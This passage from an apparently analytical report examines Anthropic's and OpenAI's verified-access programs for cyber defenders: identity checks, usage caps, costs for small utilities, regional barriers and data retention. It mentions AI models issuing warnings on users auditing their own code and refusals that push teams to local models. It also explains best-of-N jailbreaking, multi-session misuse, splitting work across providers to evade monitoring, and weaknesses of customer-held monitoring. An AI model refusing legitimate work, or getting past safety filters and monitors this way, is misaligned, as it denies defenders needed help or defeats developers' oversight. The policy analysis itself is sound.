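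The post gathered more than 500 points on Hacker News, according to KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026). This suggests that many readers shared the engineer's frustration, but some may have voted for the post because it was funny or because they wanted to argue with it. The score doesn't measure how many readers had also decided not to apply.

KIberblick advises teams that need the program to apply as an organization instead of using an employee's ID. The person who submits the application may still need to provide a photo ID, because Anthropic's instructions list it along with the organization's details. But an administrator can then add the rest of the team without a separate application for each person.

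### How many defenders give up

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many people start an application, finish it or get rejected. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported in September that thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were using Daybreak. That figure doesn't include people who gave up, so it can't be used to estimate what share of applicants failed to finish.

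The forum threads can't provide a rate either. The people who posted were unusually persistent. One exchanged more than 20 messages with Support, and another retried four or five times. People who quit after the first error had little reason to write about it, so the threads probably leave out most of those who gave up and include a large share of the angriest users.

Several people in the threads gave up on OpenAI and switched to Claude. Some of them already had approval from Anthropic, so they lost OpenAI's models but still had verified access to strong ones. If each company reported its own abandonment rate, adding the two together would overstate how many defenders were left without verified access to any strong model.

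One person who stayed with ChatGPT said they were now afraid to ask it about security at all in case they lost their account. Their requests to audit their own company's code kept triggering warnings, and OpenAI had rejected their application.

After the chat platform Discord announced face scans for access to some of its features, many communities said they would move elsewhere, The Rage reported. Some may not have followed through, and a group of friends can change chat apps more easily than a security team can replace an AI model. Discord's users also had less to gain from passing the check than defenders do. The case suggests that some people will leave a service over a face scan, but an AI developer can't use it to estimate how many.

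The research on blind and low-vision people is more specific about why applicants fail. Oommen and Sharma interviewed 16 of them about proving their identity for US government services and analyzed 219 Reddit posts. Common obstacles included photographing a document, taking a selfie for face recognition and proving that they were live people in front of the camera. Many had to ask someone else for help, which meant showing that person private information. The samples are too small to give a failure rate, and people may try harder to get a disability benefit than a security tool.

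Persona's check includes the same steps. A blind malware analyst who works comfortably with a screen reader could still need a colleague to line up the camera. Forrester adds that hardware keys can be difficult for people with limited vision or dexterity. In an earlier study that Oommen and Sharma cite, 325 blind and low-vision users in twelve countries rated fingerprints the most accessible way to sign in. Many phones can unlock a passkey with a fingerprint, but OpenAI doesn't accept a phone in place of the hardware key.

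### Ways to keep more defenders

OpenAI could run the identity check before asking anyone to buy a key. It could provisionally approve applicants who pass, then turn on access once they register the key. Accounts would have the same protection as now, and people like the Estonian resident would learn about a problem with their documents before spending €94.

OpenAI could also have a person review disputed results. The reviewer would only need to check whether OpenAI had recorded Persona's decision correctly and whether an old application was causing the problem, and wouldn't have to reveal the reason for a rejection. Attackers would request reviews too, so this would take staff time. OpenAI could start with people who had lost access through its own error.

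Cheaper keys would help some applicants. Clauday's *OpenAI Hands Out Hardware Keys* gives the discounted price of a pair as $68, about half the retail price. For someone who pays $100 a month for ChatGPT, that is about 5% of the first year's cost, so the discount is unlikely to change their mind. It matters more to a volunteer on a cheaper plan. Sending keys to 10,000 volunteers at that price would cost $680,000, less than 0.1% of the $1 billion OpenAI has committed to subsidized access and support for defenders with limited resources.

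Free hardware keys wouldn't help people who live where nobody sells a certified model. Yubico extended the discount to ten more countries in September, including Egypt, Malaysia and Mexico, but Forrester warns that keys may be unavailable in some places. Accepting software passkeys in those places would give more defenders access, but with somewhat weaker protection against account theft.

In both programs, employers vouch for their staff when they choose who gets access. OpenAI also lets organizations attest that their own sign-in system resists phishing, instead of having each member use Advanced Account Security. Relying on employers to vouch for staff is convenient but only as reliable as their hiring, since a company could unknowingly hire a member of a hacking group and then vouch for them.

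Independent researchers would need someone else to vouch for them, such as a professional body or a bug bounty platform. A platform may already know a researcher's legal name because it pays them. It could confirm to the AI developer that a handle belongs to a real adult with a good record, without passing on the name. If the account were later used in an attack, police could get the name from the platform. The platform would have to refuse to vouch for the same person twice, so that banned users couldn't return under a new handle. It would also need to face a penalty for careless approvals, such as losing the right to vouch for anyone else.

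A reusable credential would let someone prove their identity once and use the result in several programs. Defenders who applied to both Anthropic and OpenAI have had to verify their identity through Persona twice. An electronic ID could also confirm that the applicant is a real adult without sending anyone a picture of a passport. According to Biometric Update, the company behind one such system, Smart-ID, says the EU has recognized it at the "High" level of assurance. Anthropic would have to change its rule against digital IDs before applicants could use Smart-ID.

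However, anyone who stole a reusable credential might be able to use it in every program that accepted it, and an error in the credential could shut a defender out of all of them. A reusable credential also wouldn't help people who say that Persona accepted their documents but OpenAI rejected them, since they would still depend on OpenAI's decision.

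## Usage caps, fixed costs and small operators

Anthropic and OpenAI limit how much an approved organization may use a model, how many of its people may use it and which customers it may serve with it. A small water utility will never have enough staff to reach the limit on people. The limits on customers can matter much more to the utility if an outside provider handles its security.

### Limits on amount, people and customers

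Anthropic lets users on its Max and Ultra plans spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable models combined. After that, they can buy usage credits or switch to another model. The Pro plan includes no Mythos usage, so a bug bounty hunter on that plan pays extra for every Mythos request. The same limits apply to Fable, which anyone can use without passing a check, so they seem intended to ration expensive computing capacity. They would do little to contain an attacker who had gained access and could afford credits.

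The limits on users are more plausibly a safeguard, since each extra user could misuse the model or have their account stolen. Anthropic allows up to 75 users in Red Team Access and 25 in Specialized Access, and sets no default limit in Defense Access. In the two upper tiers, an organization may add only members of the team it named in its application.

In the Claude Console, every administrator counts toward the limit, including those who never use the model for security work. An organization that exceeds the limit loses access in all its workspaces until it removes enough users. Suppose a bank reaches the 75-user limit with 70 testers and five administrators. If it appoints a sixth administrator, all 70 testers lose access. Anthropic could contain the same risk by blocking only the 76th user. The Console shows the number of seats in use, so a careful administrator can avoid the problem,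 but companies often add people in a hurry during an emergency, when losing access would hurt most.

OpenAI doesn't publish a maximum number of Daybreak users or a weekly allowance for them. It relies on lists of approved users, and it advises customers whose requests fail to check whether usage or budget limits are the cause. According to *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, by default programs can reach OpenAI's most restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, only from network addresses that the customer has registered in advance, so a thief on another network can't use a stolen key.

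Limits on customers are meant to stop approved firms from passing the model's abilities to people the developer never checked. Without them, an attacker Anthropic had rejected could sign up with an approved security company and send requests through its product. Anthropic therefore requires separate approval for each service or product a firm offers, and can remove a firm that serves customers without it. Independent bug bounty work counts as internal use, even though the researcher is testing someone else's software.

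### Why fixed costs weigh more on small organizations

Getting access has a fixed cost. Someone has to read the rules, gather the evidence, change the security settings and test the result, whether one person or a hundred will use the access.

Suppose this takes 40 staff hours. That is 24 minutes per worker at a company with 100 security workers, but two weeks of work at a utility whose only administrator works 20 hours a week.

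The earlier test of whether applying is worthwhile can be written in staff hours:

p × n × s > F

where p is still the chance of approval, n is the number of people who would use the access, s is the number of hours it would save each of them in a year and F is the fixed cost in hours. Suppose access saves each user 50 hours a year and the chance of approval is 75%. The company can expect to save 3,750 hours in return for its 40. The administrator can expect to save 37.5 hours, which is less than the 40 it costs to apply.

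Raising the chance of approval to 90% would change the administrator's decision, since the expected saving would rise to 45 hours. The company would apply with or without this increase. A developer could raise the chance of approval without dropping any checks by describing its requirements clearly enough that applicants know in advance whether they qualify.

The administrator also can't neglect the utility's computers for two weeks. If he or she can spend two hours a week on the application, setup takes 20 weeks. If the lead time is 180 days and the benefit is spread evenly over it, the utility loses 78% of what it could have gained. The company can assign one employee full-time, finish in a week and lose 4%.

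The 40 hours are an assumption, and a small operator might need fewer because it has fewer accounts to configure and, on Anthropic's Team plan, nothing to switch on. A large company may need a legal review and several meetings before anyone fills in the form. But even with a team of a dozen, a utility would have to spend fewer than five hours to match the company's cost relative to its gain, and it has only one person.

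### What organizations have to prove

Defense Access has fairly light requirements. An organization gives its legal name, address and registration number, describes its security work and attests that it has certain controls in place. Until 15 December 2026, those controls are multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and the replacement of API keys at least every seven days.

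From 15 December, the multi-factor authentication must also resist phishing, as security keys and passkeys do, and the organization may no longer use long-lived API keys. Anthropic recommends switching to Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity through the system it runs on and receives a short-lived credential.

The work this change requires depends on how an operator uses Claude. An administrator who works only in a browser has no API keys to replace and may just need to set up a passkey. A utility may have a script that sends its firewall logs to Claude every night. If the contractor who wrote it has left, the utility has to find someone else who understands it before the deadline.

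These controls make it less likely that a thief will take over a defender's account, but they do little to separate defenders from attackers, because an attestation is an unverified statement by the organization and ransomware groups can also use passkeys.

Red Team Access requires much more. The organization must attest that it runs background checks, controls the devices its testers use and restricts their outbound network connections. An in-house testing team also needs proof of a wider security program, such as a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty program that has run for at least a year. Critical infrastructure operators can instead show that they have a legal security obligation and are listed in a sector registry. Most small utilities and hospitals have no testing team, so they lose little by not qualifying.

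These rules are more likely to burden small testing firms. A firm can qualify with one recognized proof, such as an accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list. Without one, it must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates. It also needs public information about its services and a recent test report, contract or client reference. A company with 50 testers probably has all of this on file, but a two-person firm with one certified tester has to pay for another certificate or find a flaw that earns it a CVE credit.

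The CVE option is a good check because a research firm may already have a CVE credit, while an impostor would have to do real security work to earn one. The one-year rule is cruder because it keeps out honest firms less than a year old along with new front companies, and a criminal group can get past it by registering a company and waiting.

OpenAI also has a business check, which Persona carries out. Organizations with Daybreak Red must use single sign-on, a central login system for all their staff. OpenAI's onboarding guide tells each team to name one person to run its first task and another to review the results, so a utility with only one administrator has nobody to review them.

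### Buying security from a provider

A provider can spread the work of applying over its customers. If it spends 40 hours on an application and serves 200 utilities, that comes to 12 minutes per utility. Its analysts can also check what the model finds, which a utility with no security staff can't do. Nobody appears to have measured how many small operators depend on providers. However, the Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* reports that several participants in a training pilot for water utilities relied entirely on outside IT vendors.

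Whether a utility can benefit this way depends on how the provider uses the model. The table applies Anthropic's categories to three arrangements a utility might want.

| Arrangement | Anthropic's category | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's analyst uses Claude to examine the utility's logs and sends a report | Managed service | Open to applications |
| Monitoring software runs Claude on the utility's alerts and displays only a finished warning | Constrained product | Open for Defense Access if data retention is on |
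| A utility employee asks Claude about an alert in the provider's chat window | Unconstrained product | Not yet available |

The managed service is the best fit for a utility with no security staff, because its employees don't have to know what to ask. In October, Anthropic was only letting firms express interest in constrained products, but it has since opened applications. The chat window would be the most useful of the three to an employee facing an alarm at night, but it would give the most control over the model to someone Anthropic hasn't checked.

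Some requirements for managed services are easier for large providers to meet. A firm offering one needs its own approval, a security contact, and a company officer who signs off on the service. A self-employed contractor who looks after three rural utilities can get Defense Access as an individual, but would probably have to verify as a business before using it for those clients.

Small providers on Anthropic's Team plan also can't limit verified access to some of their staff. An organization with verified access can't use Claude to serve customers until Anthropic approves the service. A five-person IT firm that already uses ordinary Claude for its clients would therefore have to stop when its Defense Access came through and wait about a week for approval before resuming. In the Claude Console, a firm can avoid this by keeping customer work in a separate workspace.

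OpenAI's *Daybreak Cyber partner program* accepts providers of managed services and providers of products with the model built in, if the product restricts the model to limited tasks. Providers submit a form, and OpenAI contacts those it considers a good fit. OpenAI does not promise a decision date.

In September, OpenAI said its partners were offering more than 35 products and services based on its cyber models. A utility that buys one does not need its own Daybreak approval. But OpenAI described them as tools for enterprises, so some may be too expensive for a small utility or designed for customers that have a security team.

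Relying on providers also concentrates the risk. An attacker who took over a provider's account could gain both a less restricted model and a way into its customers' systems. Still, checking one provider thoroughly is easier than checking 200 utilities, and providers that can already reach their customers' networks are targets with or without AI.

### How many small operators accept free help

There are no published application figures, so the closest evidence on small operators comes from other defensive programs, which require less from participants and in most cases are free.

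The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) scans organizations' internet-facing systems for free and sends them weekly reports on what to fix. In July 2023, 165 water and wastewater utilities were using the service, out of about 168,000 systems nationwide (about 0.1%), according to WaterISAC, the water sector's center for sharing security information. ExecutiveGov (2025) reported that the water sector's enrollment had more than tripled over two years. Tripling the July 2023 figure would still bring enrollment to only about 500 utilities, or 0.3%. Across all critical sectors, CISA (2025) counted 7,791 enrolled organizations by the end of August 2024.

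These percentages probably make the utilities look more reluctant than they are. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity of the Municipal Water Sector* (2025) explains that the country's regulated water systems include systems at campgrounds, schools and gas stations, many of which may have nothing online to scan. Only about 49,500 systems supply the same homes all year. If all 500 utilities were in that group, the share would be about 1%. That is still very low for a free service that requires little work from the utility.

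The Cyber Readiness Institute's pilot came closest to measuring abandonment. The nonprofit offered water utilities a personal coach and free training in basics such as passwords and software updates. It phoned more than 1,100 utilities and briefed industry groups. Its report gives two counts of the utilities that expressed interest, 113 and 161. Of the 72 that started the program, 43 finished and 29 (40%) dropped out.

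The utilities that dropped out didn't say why. When the institute asked participants what might keep them from acting on the training, 26 mentioned a lack of security staff, 24 a lack of money and 13 a lack of guidance. Most needed much longer than the planned six weeks. Completion rates were about the same for small, medium and large utilities, which is evidence against the idea that fixed costs mainly drive out the smallest. But participation was voluntary, so small utilities with no time to spare may never have enrolled.

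More than half of the utilities that had heard about the program from an industry association finished, compared with a third of the others. A utility may trust its association more than it trusts a stranger on the phone, or the associations may reach better-organized utilities. If trust explains part of the difference, an AI developer could reach more utilities by working through the associations than by simplifying its form.

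The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has also received few requests for cybersecurity help. The Congressional Research Service reports that the EPA got 24 from 2023 to March 2024, while it assessed the cybersecurity of 191 water systems. In 2025, the EPA looked for vulnerabilities itself, found them at 277 systems and worked to fix them. A utility with no time to apply for help may still accept it when someone calls about a specific flaw.

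Participation in CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service for exchanging technical signs of attacks, fell from 304 organizations in 2020 to 105 in 2024, according to *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. Outside the federal government, it fell from 252 to 87. The auditors attributed the decline to weak outreach, not a difficult sign-up process. The non-federal participants they interviewed found the service useful, but only 10 of the 135 organizations they approached responded. Some participants are information-sharing centers with many members of their own, so the count understates how many organizations benefit.

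Microsoft's program for rural hospitals, which offers free security assessments and training, has done much better. More than 550 hospitals, nearly a third of all rural hospitals in the US, had joined when Behncken and Burchfield's *Enhancing cybersecurity for rural health resilience* described the program's first year. The American Hospital Association's *Microsoft Plan to Help Rural Care Facilities Improve Cybersecurity Gains Traction* (2025) reported more than 700 by July 2025, which would be about two fifths.

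Several things could explain the difference. The hospital association helped create the program, many hospitals already use Microsoft's products, and joining can save them money immediately. The National Rural Health Association's *700 rural hospitals and counting* (2025) puts the discount for eligible hospitals at 60 to 75% on many products. However, the counts come from Microsoft and include any hospital that takes part, so they don't show how many fixed the problems an assessment found.

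A verified-access program requires more than any of these. The operator has to prove its identity, meet security requirements and then find work for the model. Most small operators will probably never apply unless they get much more in return.

### What the subsidies pay for

Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that operators of critical infrastructure have long lacked "the budget, manpower and time" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's $1 billion commitment, announced in September, mostly addresses the budget. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes the money as credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants recipients to use within six months. Priority goes to water systems, electric grids, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers.

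If OpenAI gave all of it to the 49,500 community water systems, each would get about $20,000 of usage. A part-time administrator could hardly use that much in six months, let alone check and fix everything the model found. If setup took 20 weeks, only about six weeks of the subsidy period would remain.

Credits don't shorten the application for Daybreak access. An operator has to request them on a separate form, and OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that a request guarantees neither funding nor access to a model. The operator still has to get Daybreak approval, meet the security requirements and find someone to do the work.

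OpenAI has recognized part of this problem. Its $1 billion commitment includes training and technical support. A pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which serves thousands of public bodies, gives an initial group hands-on help with checking and fixing flaws. After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI also offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free usage and technical assistance. It says teams used this support to review code, develop patches and confirm fixes without interrupting the water supply. OpenAI hasn't said how much of the $1 billion will pay for people instead of usage.

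Help with setup would cost comparatively little. Paying specialists $75 an hour to do all 40 hours of work for 10,000 small operators would cost OpenAI $30 million, or 3% of the commitment. The operators would still need someone to act on the results, so the help would work best for those that have a provider or an engineer but no time for paperwork.

OpenAI has also removed much of the uncertainty for American public bodies. It will approve every verified government entity for Daybreak Blue at half the standard price, which brings p in the earlier formula close to 1 for a verified city. Daybreak Red remains at full price and requires separate approval. A private water company doesn't qualify for the Blue offer, even if it does the same work as a public utility.

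Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026) describes Project Watershed 250, a six-month US government pilot that connects water utilities in Texas with security and technology firms. The firms provide free tools and help find vulnerabilities. A utility in the pilot may be able to rely on a firm that already knows how to use the model instead of learning to use it itself.

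Open-source maintainers need a different kind of help because AI tools can flood them with incorrect reports of flaws. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits run Patch the Planet, a project in which experts confirm findings and help develop patches. OpenAI says its support for open-source security totals $17 million in credits and direct help, with 41 projects under review. Maintainers of those projects get checked results without having to become skilled at using the model, but the review does not help millions of other open-source projects.

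Anthropic's largest subsidy, $100 million in usage credits for Project Glasswing, went to members it had selected, including some of the world's richest companies. The Cyber Verification Program's rules list no credits for maintainers or small operators. A volunteer maintainer on the Pro plan would pay for the subscription and also for each use of Mythos. Free usage would help that volunteer more than it would help a utility, because a maintainer already has the skill to act on what the model finds.

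### Defenders shut out by region

In June 2026, Gorsky argued in *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* that African defenders were shut out of the most capable cyber models. Gorsky's list of Project Glasswing members included no African government, company or university. Anthropic chose the members, so African governments could do nothing to change this, which made the barrier one of eligibility rather than friction. Gorsky could not rule out African members because Anthropic never named the 150 organizations it added in June.

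The argument is weaker now that organizations can apply. Anthropic's October rules don't exclude any African country by name, but they allow Anthropic to turn down an organization because of its legal environment or the risk that someone could force it to share its access. A Kenyan bank could submit flawless evidence and still be rejected on grounds it can't change. It would in effect be ineligible, but would find out only after going through the application process. OpenAI says Daybreak isn't available in every region, and its $1 billion commitment starts in the United States, with partner countries to follow. Publishing a list of the countries where applications can succeed would at least save organizations elsewhere the effort of applying.

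Removing the bar would still leave large obstacles. Gorsky cites 2023 estimates of 8,352 cybersecurity professionals in Nigeria and 57,269 in South Africa, compared with 482,985 in the United States. A Nigerian utility would therefore find it even harder than a Texas utility to hire someone to handle the application and act on the results.

African operators may also gain less from their suppliers' access. Gorsky cites an estimate that Huawei built about 70% of Africa's 4G networks. Anthropic bars Chinese-controlled companies from its models, so Huawei can't use Claude to find flaws in that equipment, although it can use Chinese models. An American phone company that buys from a Glasswing member benefits from Mythos whenever it installs a patch.

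Gorsky expected models of similar strength to spread without restrictions within six to twelve months, much faster than African countries could train specialists or build data centers. The paper therefore recommends sharing threat intelligence with international organizations and negotiating partnerships with the companies that hold the models. Managed services could also help. For example, an approved security firm abroad could examine an African bank's systems and send back a report, so the bank itself would not need to qualify for access.

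## Data retention as a condition of access

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program requires members to pass checks and to let Anthropic store their prompts and responses. Many large companies use AI under zero data retention, which means the developer discards prompts and responses once the model has answered. A security team at such a company has to give up zero retention for its verified work or obtain an exemption.

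### Why developers keep records

A filter that examines one request at a time can miss an attack spread over many requests. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* gives OpenAI's example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator could have good reasons to ask either question.

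Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a cruder method called best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. If each version had a 0.5% chance of passing the filter, 300 independent attempts would succeed about 78% of the time (1 − 0.995^300). A developer could catch this by counting each account's blocked requests, without storing any prompts. Counting wouldn't catch the person in OpenAI's example, because the filter would have no reason to block either question.

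Some real attacks also span many sessions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Stored records can also reveal that someone is using a legitimate customer's stolen login.

Developers have a stronger reason to keep records of verified users than of other customers, because they have loosened the filters that would normally block verified users' exploit requests. Stored traffic is therefore one of the few remaining ways to catch a front company that passed the checks. A careful attacker can still escape detection by dividing the work between Claude, ChatGPT and a local model, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sees the other's records.

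### What Anthropic requires

Since 9 June, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days by default, even for customers who otherwise have zero data retention. The Cyber Verification Program requires data retention for everyone enrolled, whichever model they use. A team that wants fewer refusals on Opus therefore has to accept storage that Opus doesn't normally require.

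Anthropic deletes the data automatically after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep the data or its safety systems have flagged it. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep flagged prompts and outputs for up to two years, even if the customer has zero retention. By default, no employee can read stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after a flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

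These exceptions probably affect security teams more than other customers, because penetration testers routinely send exploits that can trigger flags. Anthropic does not appear to have published how often it flags approved users or how long it keeps flagged work that their tier allows.

An organization with a retention exemption for Mythos or Fable can use every model in the program with zero retention, but only for internal work. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary exemption that lets eligible customers use Fable with zero retention in their own business applications. Anthropic can withdraw this exemption at any time. Customers without an exemption can turn on 30-day retention in a single Console workspace and keep zero retention in the others, so a bank, for example, doesn't have to change its terms for the whole company.

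Only organizations with a retention exemption can currently use the program through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. The program requires human review of automated flags by default, and Bedrock doesn't yet support that review. Bedrock customers without an exemption could apply through a different platform.

Anthropic intends to remove the bar with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers hold the stored data themselves. Pogorelec reported that it entered public beta in late November and supports Bedrock. Anthropic's program rules still describe it as unavailable, so Bedrock customers in the beta would need to ask whether they can apply yet.

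### What OpenAI requires

OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days by default. It keeps them longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people. Eligible API customers can get approval for zero retention. Before using GPT-6 Cyber in a zero-retention project, a customer must set up Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's counterpart to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. OpenAI mentions no such condition for the other Daybreak models.

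OpenAI, too, can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models if it gives written notice. It may then apply what it calls Private Retention, storing the customer's content in encrypted form and excluding it from human review unless the law requires it. If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead impose Safety Retention, under which its staff may read content that a classifier has flagged.

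| Arrangement | Who holds the stored content | Who at the developer can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, standard retention | Anthropic, or the cloud provider on Bedrock and Google Cloud | Approved reviewers, for example after a flag |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | Nobody |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | Nobody, unless the customer shares it |
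| OpenAI, Private Retention | OpenAI | Nobody, unless the law requires a review |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI | Staff, if a classifier flags it |

### How customer-held storage works

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer sets up storage in its own cloud account and encrypts it with its own keys. Claude's inputs and outputs go there, and neither Anthropic nor the cloud provider keeps a copy after the transfer. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or the use of stolen credentials. On Bedrock, Amazon runs the monitoring and the data stays within Amazon's systems.

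When the monitor finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case, a report that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team collects the report and looks up the conversations in its own records. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and data transfer.

Private Safety Processing also searches related interactions for patterns while the customer holds the data. The main difference is that Anthropic sends the alert to the customer, while OpenAI gives the customer the full alert and also receives its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account (OpenAI, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026).

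### A tester with a confidentiality agreement

A penetration tester collects a client's passwords, network maps and details of unpatched flaws, and the contract usually limits who else may see them. If the contract forbids sharing this data with anyone, the tester can't send it to Claude even under zero retention, because Anthropic's computers would still process it. The retention condition matters when a contract lets suppliers process the data but not store it.

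Anthropic's exemption doesn't solve this problem because it covers only internal use, and paid testing for clients is external. The client also can't apply for access and lend it to the tester, since Anthropic wants the testing firm itself to apply.

The firm can ask its clients for permission. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that adding a supplier that holds data is a lot of work for large businesses, which have to notify their own customers and update contracts. A testing firm that has 40 clients and spends an hour corresponding with each would need 40 hours, as long as the whole application took in the earlier example. If eight refused, the firm would need other tools for a fifth of its clients.

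Requiring data retention adds friction even when a firm's clients agree to it, and if they refuse, the firm legally cannot accept the requirement. Clearly explaining who can read the data might persuade some clients, but the firm would still need their consent.

### A researcher with a valuable flaw

An independent researcher who finds a serious flaw in a popular phone can usually describe it to Claude without breaking any law or contract, unless a buyer has already paid for secrecy. But someone could steal or misuse the stored record of that conversation before the manufacturer ships a patch.

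Suppose the researcher works on the flaw for 60 days and the patch comes out 90 days after that. Anthropic would normally delete the last records 30 days after the work ended. If its systems flagged those records, Anthropic could still have them when the patch came out, so a thief would have 90 days instead of 30 to steal them while the flaw was unpatched. After the patch, the records would be worth much less to a thief, so keeping them for two years would add little to the risk.

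If the flaw is worth $500,000, a 0.1% chance of a leak costs the researcher $500 on average, and a 1% chance costs $5,000. The researcher has no good way to tell which probability is more accurate, so a cautious one would probably leave the most valuable details out of the prompt or work locally.

Clearer terms would remove part of the worry. Anthropic already promises not to train on retained API data without permission. It could also tell approved researchers whether their permitted work is likely to trigger a flag, and offer to delete flagged records once a reviewer has cleared them. The remaining risk of a break-in to the stored data is a real drawback, though perhaps a small one.

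Individuals have few ways to avoid data retention. Anthropic's zero-retention arrangements don't cover the Pro, Max or Ultra plans, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reported that the June policy would still apply to non-enterprise subscribers. OpenAI offers zero retention to eligible API customers, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* explains, so someone using Daybreak Blue through a personal ChatGPT plan doesn't get it.

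### A hospital with patient data in its logs

A hospital investigating a break-in may need to analyze records of who opened which patient's file. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA allows the hospital to share these records with a supplier that has signed a business associate agreement, a contract that makes the supplier responsible for protecting them. The supplier must sign the agreement even if it stores none of the data.

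Data retention doesn't make it illegal to process patient data with an AI service. Anthropic describes its HIPAA arrangement as an alternative to zero retention under which it may store patient data with encryption, access controls and audit logs. Eligible organizations can accept the standard agreement in the Console, and it takes effect within about an hour. OpenAI also allows approved customers with a healthcare agreement to process patient data under Private Retention or Safety Retention.

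Anthropic's agreement doesn't cover the Pro plan or patient data typed directly into the Console, and the API rejects some features, such as running code on Anthropic's servers. An analyst can use Claude Code only if Anthropic covers it through a qualifying Enterprise setup. The hospital must also check which setups can use Mythos models under the agreement.

For a hospital with the right agreement, retention means extra setup and restricted features. Without the agreement, the hospital faces a legal barrier because of the missing contract, not the 30-day storage. Better instructions could reassure an IT manager who wrongly assumes that HIPAA forbids all retention. Anthropic could help by putting a short guide for hospitals next to the application form, since the relevant rules are now spread over several pages.

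### Whether retention keeps defenders away

Companies have objected to data retention. Anthropic predicted in a risk report that the retention rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to Channel Insider. It later acknowledged that many businesses, especially in regulated industries, struggled to use models that required it. It developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers, including every US bank whose failure could threaten the global financial system.

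CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. This claim is too broad, because the GDPR allows a supplier to store personal data if there is a legal basis and a suitable contract. Some of these companies may have been prohibited from using the models, while others may have decided that the legal work wasn't worthwhile.

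Most of this evidence concerns businesses that wanted Fable for ordinary work. Their priorities may differ from those of a security team that needs fewer refusals to do its job. The customers Anthropic quotes were also helping to design a product they wanted, which gave them a reason to emphasize the problem it would solve.

Companies' actions are more informative than their statements, but there are few examples. Anthropic offered temporary exemptions while it spent months building an alternative, which suggests that retention was losing it business or that it feared it would. OpenAI also saw a competitive opportunity. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's August announcement with Anthropic's 30-day rule. Neither company has shown how many defenders declined access because of retention requirements.

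The clearest example of a defender's choice is Crowdfense. InternetUA reported that the company does its exploit work locally to keep the material on its own infrastructure. Even a promise of zero retention wouldn't meet that requirement, because the prompts would still go to the developer's computers. It is unclear from the report whether Crowdfense turned down verified access.

The developer who chose not to apply in November named the loss of retention exemptions as one of several reasons, so it's impossible to tell whether different retention rules would have changed the decision. Hugging Face's switch to a local model also kept its attack data in-house, but SANS's *SEC536* attributes the switch to refusals. Counting every team that works locally as deterred by retention rules would therefore exaggerate their effect.

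Concern about custody of its data did not, however, keep FIS, which runs software for banks, out of Project Glasswing. FIS was already testing its systems with Anthropic's most advanced models through the project when it praised the planned safeguards, though it may have had special terms.

### What the remedies give up

Customer-held storage solves much of the confidentiality problem for organizations that can use it, but it makes the developer depend on the customer to preserve evidence. If Anthropic discovers a new attack technique in March, its investigators can't read through February's conversations in every customer's storage to find earlier cases. A dishonest customer could also try to delete its records or withdraw the keys, though the developer could respond by cutting off the customer's access.

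Fully automated review lacks a person who can judge a flag against the actual conversation. Anthropic says such a person helps by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. Under its new system, the customer's staff do this work. They are well suited to catching a stolen login, a rogue employee or an AI agent that has exceeded its instructions, because the customer wants to stop all three.

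It is much weaker against the ransomware group with a front company, which would receive the warnings about its own attack. Anthropic chooses which organizations are eligible, and its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply. But a group that got through those checks would no longer have to worry about an Anthropic employee reading its conversations.

OpenAI's design handles this case better because the company learns the category and severity of each alert and can suspend the account. But it may suspend an honest tester, because an authorized attack and a criminal one can produce the same alert. The tester could appeal by sharing the conversation, but that might breach the tester's contract with the client. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds its private infrastructure, lists appeals among the remaining challenges for such systems.

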